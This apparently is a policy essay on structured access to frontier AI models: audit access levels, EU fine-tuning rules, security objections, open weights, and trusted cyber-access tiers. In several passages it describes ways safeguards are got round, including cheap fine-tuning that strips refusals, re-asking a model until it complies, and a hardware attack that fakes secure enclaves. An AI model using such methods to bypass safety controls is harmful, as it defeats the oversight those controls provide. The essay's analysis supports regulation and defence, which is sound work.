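At the last step, the auditor gets the full weights on a controlled site, such as a locked room at the developer's offices with computers that can't send files out. The auditor can then run any test, including ones for which nobody has built an interface. The developer can control the doors and devices and record the sessions, but a single failure could leak the weights, which would then work anywhere. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers rather than keeping it on such a site. Hurel and colleagues recount that the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

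Access doesn't always deepen in this order. A customer can fine-tune a model through an interface without seeing any of its activations. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) point out that a researcher can switch off part of a model and observe the effect without knowing the numbers that part contained. Auditors can also use information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data and internal test results. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access, and a developer can grant it at any level of access to the model itself.

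### How a provider can supervise fine-tuning

A provider can screen training examples before using them, much as it filters ordinary requests. This should catch openly dangerous material, but it means the provider reads the examples, which may be a problem for a hospital with patient records. A customer that can't show its data to the provider has a good reason to ask for the weights instead, so strict screening could push some careful customers towards the form of access that is hardest to supervise.

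Because no filter catches everything, the provider also needs to test the tuned model. It can send the same dangerous requests to the original and tuned models, and withhold the tuned one if it refuses fewer of them. A small test proves little, because even if the model passes all of *n* randomly chosen tests, the provider can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3/*n* of the time. After the model passes 1,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million such requests.

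Filters that run separately from the model keep working after the customer has tuned it. The provider can therefore sell fine-tuning and still block dangerous requests or replies, as long as the tuned copy stays on its servers.

The provider can also limit who may fine-tune a model and by what method. Bucknall and Trager would give researchers at least ordinary fine-tuning on examples, and keep more flexible methods for trusted researchers who can show they need them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to use safeguards robust enough, given how they distribute the model, to withstand attacks, including attacks by fine-tuning. A signatory that sells fine-tuning therefore has to plan for customers who abuse it.

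### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. In *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the Commission proposed that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

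As an indication of such a change, the European Commission (2025) uses training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The threshold depends on what the modifier can find out:

- If the modifier knows or can estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is one third of that amount.
- If not, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
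- If not, and the original is any other general-purpose model, the threshold is one third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. An imaginary model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The threshold for a modifier is a third of that total, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

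A hospital that tunes this model on 100 million tokens of clinical notes uses 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and would need about 33,000 times as much to cross the threshold. Since *N* is the same for the original training and the tuning, the threshold is equivalent to 3.3 trillion tokens, a third as much text as the developer used. If the hospital could not find out or estimate the original figure, the fallback threshold would be slightly lower, at 2.8 trillion tokens.

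The fallback is much harsher for models just below the systemic-risk line. If a model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the ordinary threshold is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier who doesn't know the training compute and can't estimate it faces a threshold 90 times lower. With a 100-billion-parameter model, the modifier would reach that threshold after training on about 56 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore expose its customers to duties they would otherwise avoid.

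For most models, a modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy for it. If the original carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. For fine-tuning through an API, the Commission notes in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. The hospital's tuning might therefore count as the developer's modification. This would be sensible, since only the developer can thoroughly test or withdraw the tuned copy.

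The guidelines do not bind courts, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will base enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. In 2025, it said that few modifications might reach the threshold and that the rule was mainly forward-looking.

### Is compute a good measure of changed risk?

A company can at least calculate compute before training starts, without testing the model or agreeing on what counts as dangerous. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson defended the related 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models on similar grounds. The one-third rule also treats large and small models alike, because training a larger model on the same amount of new text takes more compute.

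Measuring compute works fairly well for documentation and copyright duties. Someone who uses a third of the original compute has probably added a lot of data, and regulators and copyright owners have an interest in knowing what that data was.

The one-third compute threshold works badly for dangerous capabilities. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning almost entirely removed the safeguards of large language models. Someone could do this with a tiny fraction of the threshold compute and change the model's risk far more than a hospital would by adding a trillion tokens of medical records. The Commission's general test would cover such a case, since it includes a significant change in systemic risk and the compute figure is only "indicative". But the FAQ reads more like a fixed rule, under which modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass one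 third. A modifier relying on the FAQ would assume that fine-tuning with little compute never triggers provider duties.

Classifying everyone who cheaply modifies a model as a provider would probably not help much either. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals launched in 2023, whose creator claimed to have tuned an open model on data about malware. Someone who builds such a tool won't send the Commission a summary of its training data. The duties would instead fall on thousands of harmless firms, most of which have no staff who can test a model for biological or cyber risks.

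The Commission makes large modifiers responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how their changes will affect the risk. But a provider can foresee that some customers will tune its model with little compute, and under the code its safeguards should withstand this. The Commission's reasoning therefore implies that the provider should be responsible for the effects of such tuning. If the tuning takes place on the provider's servers, it is also the company best able to carry out that duty, because it could compare each model before and after tuning and report any serious loss of safeguards, however little compute the customer used. If customers tune downloaded weights, nobody can make the comparison for all of them.

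### What researchers and auditors need

Many researchers complain that outsiders can do too little with AI models. Bucknall and Trager examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers about the access they needed. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used models their company had built. Of the 18 academic papers, ten used open-source models and five used an API. Alignment research aims to make models behave as their users want. None of the 19 alignment papers used an API, and almost three quarters involved fine-tuning.

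Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said the access available to them strongly affected which projects they took on. Eight complained that they lacked information about the models. One published author had explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with human feedback, then learned that the assumption was wrong. Researchers who study how models work inside needed "everything", in one interviewee's words, while those who test what models can do could still do plenty of useful work by asking a model questions and reading its answers.

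The sample probably understates the problem. Thirty of the papers came from a search of five AI organisations' own publications, and the other 36 cited those papers. A count of published papers also misses projects that people abandoned for lack of access, so the interviews matter more than the counts. Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API" that offers output probabilities, fine-tuning, continued access to old versions, families of related models and more information about each model. Trusted researchers would get the more sensitive parts.

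Some outsiders mainly need earlier access. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, calls for closing the gap between what developers' staff and outside safety researchers can use, largely so that outsiders can use the best models for safety work. Text-only access to an unreleased model would help with that far more than a full set of activations from last year's model.

Casper and colleagues argue that text-only access is too weak for audits. An auditor can prove that a model has a fault by eliciting it, but can't prove that the fault is absent with any finite number of questions. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it, and a model's explanations of its answers often misdescribe how it reached them. A poor audit may do harm by giving the public false confidence.

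*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that text-only access should be the legal minimum because it provides concrete evidence of what the actual system does, works for any design and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. A regulator can learn a great deal from outputs about whether a hiring tool rejects more women, but needs deeper access for assurance that a model can't help design a pathogen.

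Casper and colleagues survey techniques but do not compare two audits of the same model with different access, so it is uncertain how much more an auditor would find with more access. Their evidence is strongest for image models, where auditors can use gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the result. Text is harder to adjust in this way, and they acknowledge that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees also doubted in 2023 that tools for reading a model's internals were ready to support confident claims about safety.

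The case for deeper access is strongest for fine-tuning, or for access to a version without safeguards. A tester who asks an ordinary model for help with a toxin and gets a refusal still doesn't know what the model could do if someone got past the refusal. The tester needs to know that to judge the damage a jailbreak or a leak could do.

Some outsiders now get more than text-only access to models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) gives the examples of CAISI and AISI, the US and British government testing bodies, and the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research. But it notes that access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to a text-only API.

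### What the EU code gives outside evaluators

The EU code comes closest to requiring such access, though only from companies that sign it. Signatories must get qualified independent evaluators to assess a model before its release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the code's examples of adequate access: activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. The institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the code also names fine-tuning as one way to bring out a model's full abilities in tests.

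The European Commission's code requires companies to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to a model after its release. Evaluators must be able to use the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can provide this access through an API, on its premises or on its own hardware. It may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. It also may not retaliate against them for publishing, as long as they follow rules such as not misusing user data. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

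These promises have large exceptions. A company needn't provide either kind of access for a model that is as safe as one already assessed, and it can go without evaluators before release if it can't find any after reasonable efforts. The company also writes the criteria for choosing post-release evaluators, though it must publish those criteria.

No one has settled what counts as "adequate" access. Hurel and colleagues classify fine-tuning as grey-box access, their middle level, while Casper and colleagues group it with white-box access, meaning full access to the model's internals. A contract for "grey-box access" could therefore include fine-tuning or leave it out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues, 2026) treats information about the model and time for the evaluation as separate needs. An auditor with full access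 for three days may find less than one with API access for three months.

Binding law offers outsiders less. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the AI Act requires risk assessments without setting minimum conditions for outside research, and that British and US proposals were voluntary. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but this doesn't give universities access. The EU has gone further for social media and search engines. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* notes that the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data. A similar rule for AI would also need to specify what researchers may do with a model, because otherwise a company could comply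 by giving them a free chatbot account.

### The security objections

Developers object that secrets or weights could leak through each outsider with deep access. RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix is the most detailed attempt to sort these risks. Hurel and colleagues developed it through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project. The matrix covers only closed models and excludes access by regulators and police.

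The table gives the ratings most relevant here. Each cell shows how much one kind of access would contribute to one kind of harm. "High" means the access is a primary means of attack, and the attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps substantially, and "low" means its contribution is limited or indirect.

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its purpose |
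|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| System settings | Not applicable | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High | Not applicable |

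Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access. They also warn that text-only access carries real risks, so a developer that refuses auditors anything deeper still faces them. Stolen credentials and forgotten accounts make every kind of access more dangerous. Ordinary remedies include hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically.

The ratings come from expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that not all of their examples involve evaluators. The matrix also puts fine-tuning through an interface in the same row as unrestricted changes to the weights. Tampering is a serious danger if the altered model reaches other users, but much less of a danger if an auditor fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer later deletes.

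Casper and colleagues reply to the main objections. An interface can let auditors run calculations on a model's internals without downloading the weights. Auditors can also write their tests using a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Auditors who need full access can work on site, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already work under, would deter deliberate leaks.

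Unlike removing uranium, copying a weights file leaves the original intact, so the developer may not notice. This weakens the comparison with nuclear inspections. Weights can also leak through an interface; Casper and colleagues point out that sharing a few may be harmless, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the rest. They call designing a secure and flexible interface an open problem, and suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

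The risk from auditors also has to be compared with the risk a developer already accepts from its own staff. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. A developer that lets its researchers work with the weights under a confidentiality agreement needs a specific reason to refuse an auditor who accepts the same terms and works in a locked room.

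## Are downloadable weights one more step on the scale, or the end of it?

Making weights downloadable ends most regulation by degree for the provider, because users keep the weights they download, unlike an auditor who works with them in a locked room. Some intermediate arrangements keep access adjustable, but only while someone other than the user controls the machine that runs the model.

### What the provider loses

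*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer who regrets a release can ask the sites that distribute the weights to remove them. Removal stops new downloads from those sites, but users who already have copies can still pass them on through file-sharing networks.

Downloadable weights also remove caps on volume and speed, so the only limit left is the cost of computing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026 by AISI, the British government's testing body, gives the price of simulated break-ins that used 100 million tokens each. At advertised prices, a run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The imaginary student from the first section, capped at 2 million tokens a month, would need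 more than four years to use 100 million tokens.

Safeguards are also weak once a model can be downloaded. Filters that run on the provider's servers aren't part of the download, and trained-in refusals are cheap to remove. According to a joint report by two US House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking again.

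Some control remains after a developer releases a model's weights. Many users rent computers to run open models, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange monitoring with the companies that host them. Courts can also punish people for what they do with a model. Both measures work better against an ordinary business than against a criminal with private hardware. Even businesses can be hard to trace, because someone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

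*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) treats openness as a matter of degree, since people who lack computers or expertise may be unable to use even a freely licensed model. That is true, but a regulator can't adjust those degrees, because they depend on the user's money and skill.

### Halfway forms of possession

With a gated download, users must apply or accept a licence before they get the file. The developer chooses the first recipients and can sue those who break the terms, but any recipient could leak the file. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, 20 recipients give an 18% chance of a leak and 300 give a 95% chance. The weights of both LLaMA and Stable Diffusion leaked while their developers were still limiting who could have them.

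A licence is more useful for regulating large companies. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026 under its own licence. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must go through a security review before it offers the model to others as a service. Everyone else may run, fine-tune and sell the model without a review. The clause applies to the big cloud companies, which would probably comply because they have assets to lose, but a criminal group below the revenue threshold can avoid the review without breaking the licence.

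A provider can instead put the weights in a data centre reserved for one customer. How much control the provider keeps depends on who administers the machines. In 2024 Microsoft ran GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud that it operated without an internet connection. The operator of such a cloud can still cap use, keep filters running and delete the model, although it may have to promise not to read the requests. If the customer's own staff control the servers, only the contract limits what the customer can do. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral posted one of Mistral's models online. The copy carried a watermark, which can help trace a leak but can't undo it.

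Special hardware could in principle enforce the developer's limits even on a machine that someone else owns. The developer encrypts the weights, and the processor decrypts them only in a protected area, after proving to the developer's server that it is running approved software. That software can count tokens, apply filters and stop working unless the developer renews a key each month. A foreign ministry could then use the model without sending its documents elsewhere, and the developer could still cap its usage or shut the model off.

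The evidence suggests that such hardware does not hold up well against its owner. In October 2025 university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove they are protected, and showed that an attacker could use these keys to fake the protection on Nvidia's AI chips as well. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a ministry with its own data centre has. For now the hardware protects better against hackers on the network than against the customer. It would be safer in a building that neither the customer nor its government controls, but many customers would then lose their reason for wanting it.

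A developer that delays releasing a model's weights keeps every control until the release date and none afterwards, so the value of the delay depends on what people do in the meantime. Zhipu added two weeks of safety evaluation before it published GLM-5.3 because of the model's cyber abilities. Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but it isn't enough for everyone else to repair their software. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

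In a comment to NTIA, Anthony Barrett proposed that developers first offer a model through an interface, and publish the weights only after a long enough period without substantial harm. This is a better rule than a fixed number of weeks, but the amount of harm done through an interface with working filters may be weak evidence of how much a copy without them would do.

### What does a release add?

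Kapoor and colleagues argue that the relevant harm is *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. In their method, the analyst first specifies who the attacker is and how the attack would work. The analyst then describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete.

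The method gives different results for different harms. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because users could tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models ran on a phone or laptop. They found little for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models.

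The cyber judgement has held up poorly. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had successfully used open models in this way, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This account doesn't establish whether the attacker ran a downloaded copy or used DeepSeek's own service, and estimating marginal risk requires that information.

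Much also depends on the baseline for judging an open model, which should be what its potential users can already get elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier. That is the wrong baseline when the closed model is itself restricted. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its cyber abilities. An open model that equalled it would not exceed the frontier, but would give criminals abilities they couldn't get before.

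Even with the right baseline, small steps can add up. If each open model is only slightly better than the last, then after several releases the public may have a model that nobody would have approved as a single release.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues put more weight on irreversibility in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argue that some highly capable models will be too risky to open-source, at least at first, and favour staged release and structured access, which can provide some of the benefits of open-sourcing. Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence of marginal risk in the paper's discussion of cyberattacks, but added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed.

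The dispute is largely about who should have to prove what before a release. If a developer makes an ability public *k* months before anyone else would have, the marginal harm is roughly the harm done in those *k* months. When *k* is close to zero, withholding the model prevents almost no harm, so it makes sense to demand evidence before restricting release. When *k* is a year, that evidence may come only from a year of attacks, and Seger and colleagues have the better argument. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

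### How far behind are open models?

How quickly open models catch up also limits what restricting a closed model can achieve. Epoch AI measured this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score so far on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which the best model at the time was not significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months.

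"Not significantly better" is a generous test, because Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

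AISI tested models' cyber ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated network attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

| Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
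| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Building complete attacks on software flaws | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 5 months, behind Mythos Preview | House Homeland Security Committee |

The last figure comes from an unnamed American AI developer, which presumably competes with Zhipu, and covers only one skill. The gap in general ability may have narrowed since May. Zhipu reports that GLM-5.3 matched Claude Fable 5, released less than three months earlier, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The overall lag in late 2026 seems to be three to seven months, with cyber ability towards the longer end.

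Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability on 1 January and an open model will match it *m* months later. If *m* is 4 and a regulator restricts the closed model at once, the public gets the ability around 1 May, four months later than it otherwise would have. If the regulator takes *d* months to act, the restriction keeps the ability from the public for at most about *m* − *d* months. If the regulator takes six weeks, that is two and a half months when *m* is 4 and five and a half when *m* is 7. If writing the rule takes half a year, the restriction may come too late to have any effect.

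Limits that prevented distillation would probably lengthen the lag, however, since some open models gained part of their ability that way. Even a lag of a few months is useful. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws. If the American developer is right about GLM-5.3, keeping Mythos Preview from the public gave defenders between four and five months.

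### What restriction would cost

Independent researchers would lose the most obvious benefit of downloadable weights, which is being able to study a model without anyone's permission. An auditor can study a closed model on the provider's premises only if the provider allows it. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers also need stable copies to reproduce results after a provider retires a model, and that some experiments require a model without filters. One team wanted to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic speech, which most closed models would suppress. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research.

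Competition would suffer too. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 computing prices, an expense that a small firm avoids by downloading them. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI calculated from advertised prices that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Open weights do much less to reduce concentration in chips and computing, because everyone still has to buy or rent the same hardware.

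Local control matters most to users who have confidential data or plan far ahead. A hospital can run an open model without sending records to anyone, and no provider can change or withdraw the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

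Research programmes and customer clouds could preserve much of the research and privacy, but they can't make users independent of the provider. A provider that can enforce a limit can also raise its prices or retire the model.

### US policy since 2024

On 30 July 2024, NTIA (2024) recommended that the US government monitor for risks from open weights but not restrict the weights of systems then available. It wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it, and to keep the option of restricting certain classes of weights later. Restrictions might have faced a constitutional challenge, since some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech.

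That advice came from the Biden administration and concerned much weaker models, but the Trump administration has not imposed a general restriction either. On 4 August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempts open models. According to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency, it asks developers to submit only closed US models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, and submission is voluntary. Officials might review open models later if their abilities increased sharply. The White House had no plans to publish the framework (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Later that month, a White House list of 15 critical technologies omitted open-weight AI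 (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

Exempting open models from testing is backwards on safety grounds, because the last useful test of an open model comes before release, whereas a provider can still correct a closed model afterwards. The exemption is easier to understand politically. The best open models are Chinese, so testing American ones would miss them and might slow the domestic competitors that Washington wants. The House committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative.

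Officials have looked for other ways to discourage use of the Chinese models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Beijing might also cut off part of the supply itself. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reports that Chinese officials considered stopping foreigners from downloading the most advanced weights while letting them use the models online.

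*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story of 18 November, describes a plan to make American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would include Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The plan would rely on embarrassment rather than new restrictions, and whether it had much support within the administration was unclear.

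## Who is admitted to the higher tiers, and who decides?

Closed models' lead of a few months over open models is most useful if defenders can use the best closed models during that time. In 2026 the leading US developers therefore set up trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. At first the companies alone chose those users. By the autumn the US government was helping to choose some of them and had written an unpublished framework for restricted releases.

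### How the programmes grew

On 7 April, Anthropic gave large technology and security firms a preview of Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing (Nolan, 2026). About 50 organisations took part at first. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers compromised it, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

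That test favours suppliers of widely used software. A rural hospital would fail it, and would benefit from Glasswing only when one of its software suppliers fixed a flaw.

OpenAI planned to admit a wider group. In April it added levels to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, where users who pass stricter verification get more powerful abilities and those at the top level get a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers: Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced research and simulated attacks. Google followed with its Fairwind programme, which offers vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing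 alarm* (2026).

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in October. Any security professional can now apply for access to Mythos under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which previously covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. The table gives the main terms of both companies' tiers, with OpenAI's taken from its current help page for Daybreak.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Cap on users |
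|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on a paid plan | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | None by default |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them | 75 |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | Tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | 25 |
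| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals of defensive work, on some models | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, plus specialised cyber models | None stated |

### What applicants must prove

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work. Members of the lowest tier must use two-step logins and replace their API keys (passwords that let programs use the model) at least once a week.

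Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A testing firm must also show professional standing, for example through an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can offer a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services and a redacted sample of recent work. These requirements make usage caps effective, because a criminal can't produce 25,000 identities that meet them. But applicants only attest to many of the security controls, while Anthropic's software enforces a few, such as key expiry.

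Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain which tasks they can't do with the tier below. Anthropic and the US government review each of these applications together.

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is so loose that OpenAI could use it to turn down almost anyone. OpenAI also states that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

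Anthropic's earlier October version of the programme's rules gives more detail about refusals. The company considers whether it can verify the organisation, whether the work is defensive, and the applicant's legal environment, including the risk that the access could be diverted or the applicant compelled to hand it over. It is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible worries, but an honest firm can do little about its country's laws. If those laws are the reason for a refusal, the firm needs to know, or it will waste time collecting more certificates.

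### What the higher tiers unlock

In August OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced attack requests, such as getting around a login or linking several flaws into a working break-in. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

On this test, nearly all the difference lies between Blue and Red. Blue removes the filters around the model but not the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. The test leaves out the everyday defensive work for which OpenAI designed Blue, so Blue users may gain far more than half a percentage point in practice. Still, if a regulator had to put its strictest checks at one boundary, it should choose the one between Blue and Red.

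The restricted August model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, refused fewer requests than the public GPT-5.6 Sol but wasn't always more skilled. It did worse at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter reports. By November, OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, which it says outperforms the general GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

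The same tier can also give users less access as models improve. Blue users get fewer refusals than the public from GPT-6 Sol, but they face the same safeguards as the public on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Even Red customers need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. If a law referred to tiers only by name, the company would decide what each tier permits, so the law would have to list the permissions.

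Some users can benefit from a restricted model without passing the checks. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't put questions to the model. Anthropic reasons that most of the risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model towards an attack. This arrangement should help a rural hospital more than any of the tiers. Its safety depends on customers scanning only their own code, because a list of flaws in somebody else's program is much of what an attacker wants.

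### Monitoring and removal

Vetted users give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps their prompts to Mythos models and the responses for 30 days, and people review some of the automatic warnings. Some organisations are exempt. A security team's prompts may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in its employer's systems, which would make the stored prompts worth stealing.

Users also worry about what the provider will do with their work. In late October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Many were angry because they feared their data would train a future competitor. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson that customers could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. A regulator that required monitoring could settle the question in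 advance by forbidding providers to use the records for anything else.

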